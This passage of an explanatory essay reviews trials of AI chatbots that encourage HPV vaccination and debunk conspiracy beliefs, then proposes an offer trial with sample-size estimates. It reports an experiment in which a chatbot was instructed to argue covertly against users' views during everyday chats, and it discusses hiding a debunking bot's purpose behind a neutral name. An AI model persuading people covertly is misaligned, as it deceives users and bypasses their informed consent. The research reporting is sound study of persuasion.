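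The chatbots' effect had faded by 45 days, when only the parents who had read the written material were still more inclined to vaccinate than those who had received no message. The results at 15 days are less clear. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect in the earlier analysis, but ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that the conversational chatbot still had one in the published version. No message increased the number of parents who said that their child had been vaccinated.

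A static text did surprisingly well, given that a list of facts barely changed beliefs about the Trump shooting and Charlie Kirk's death. Parents' worries about a vaccine may be similar enough for a well-written page to answer most of them, while people have more varied reasons for believing a conspiracy theory.

However, the three-minute rule may have made the page look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal wondered whether all hesitant parents would choose to spend that long on a government website, and noted that chatbots are more interactive. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the text, so some of them may have found it more engaging. A trial that offered the page to one group and the chatbot to another, with no minimum time, would show which one parents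 use more.

### Why the two vaccine trials differ

| | School trial in China (Hou and colleagues) | Online trial (Sehgal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot group received | A link and reminders for two weeks | At least three minutes of conversation |
| Comparison | Usual care | No message, or written material |
| Willingness at the start | 73% willing | Average of 28 out of 100* |
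| Intention to vaccinate | No detectable difference | Higher at first, no difference after 45 days |
| Vaccinated or booked | 7.1% against 1.8% | – |
| Vaccinated | 1.3% against 0.1% | No detectable difference |

*Earlier analysis of 930 parents.

The school trial estimates the effect of an institution offering parents a chatbot and repeatedly reminding them about it, which depends on how many parents accept the offer. The online trial estimates the effect of a short conversation that the researchers required parents to have, so it provides almost no evidence about how many would accept such an offer.

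The parents were also very different. Most of those in China were willing to vaccinate and could move straight to booking. Most of those in the online trial were reluctant, so a rise of 10 points would still leave the average parent unlikely to vaccinate. The usual-care group in China is also a weaker comparison than a government page that parents had to read.

The results on vaccination itself don't really conflict. The online trial had about 320 parents in each group. If the chatbot had raised vaccination by 1.2 percentage points, as the offer did in China, about four more children would have been vaccinated in a group that size, too few to tell apart from chance.

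*Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Students* (2025), a registered trial that also includes parents of schoolgirls, could help explain the difference. Its four groups receive a chatbot, educational videos, both or neither, so the researchers can compare the chatbot with the videos as well as with nothing.

### Putting the argument into everyday chats

Another way to reach people who would not opt in would be to present the argument in services they already use. More than a billion people use AI, and an assistant could in principle argue against a false belief whenever the subject came up.

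Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion about an economic policy on 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against their existing view whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had the same chatbot without this instruction. A third also had the uninstructed chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

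Eight weeks of quiet argument moved views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 21. The quiet argument may have failed because the policy seldom came up, because a few remarks in a conversation about something else don't persuade people, or both. A conspiracy theory might come up even less often than economic policy, except among people preoccupied with it.

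Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger from AI, since a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. For a debunking chatbot, the same fact is a limit on how much good it can do. Suppose an open conversation always moves views by 21 points, and nobody else changes. The average change among everyone offered the conversation would then be

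- 0.08 points if 0.4% accept, as with the unpaid Meta advertisements;
- 1 point if about one in 21 accepts, which matches the eight weeks of quiet argument;
- 17 points if 81% accept, as in the Chinese schools.

These figures combine different subjects and populations, and people who accept may be easier or harder to persuade than average. But acceptance rates differ about 200-fold between the advertisements and the schools, and no plausible improvement in the chatbot's arguments could make up for a difference that large.

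The result also weakens the case for hiding a chatbot's purpose. Concealing the whole argument inside other conversations was deceptive and removed nearly all of the effect. A less candid name than DebunkBot might still help a little with people who do start talking, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a persuasive aim makes a conversation less effective. A neutral name could also get more people to start talking.

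Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world. The experiment with quiet argument fits that view. The Chinese trial is a partial exception, because parents used the chatbot in their own time and some then acted, though it changed few minds about the vaccine. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. The Chinese trial fits the point about existing views, but the 21-point shift after one open conversation is evidence against it.

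### An offer trial for a debunking chatbot

Nobody appears to have run an offer trial with conspiracy believers. Researchers could ask a large group of people about several theories as part of a general survey, then send a random half of the believers an invitation to try DebunkBot. A few weeks later, they would ask both halves about the same theories. Unlike the website's data, the results would include believers who ignored the invitation and those who left after one reply.

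The main obstacle is the number of people the trial would need. Suppose the conversation lowers belief by 12 points among those who take part, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. If 80% of the invited believers take part, the invitation lowers belief by an average of 9.6 points, and the trial would need a little over 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 5% take part, the average effect is 0.6 points, and the trial would need about 27,000 people per group for the same chance.

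Researchers could start with a cheaper study that measures only how many believers accept an invitation. They could randomly vary whether the invitation comes from a university, a doctor or a relative, and whether it promises a debate or a second opinion. A few thousand believers would be enough to find an invitation that raised acceptance from 5% to 10%, and a full trial could then use that invitation.

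Even the full trial would only partly address Imhoff's objection. It would include believers who refuse to talk to a chatbot that contradicts them, but only those willing to answer a researcher's survey.
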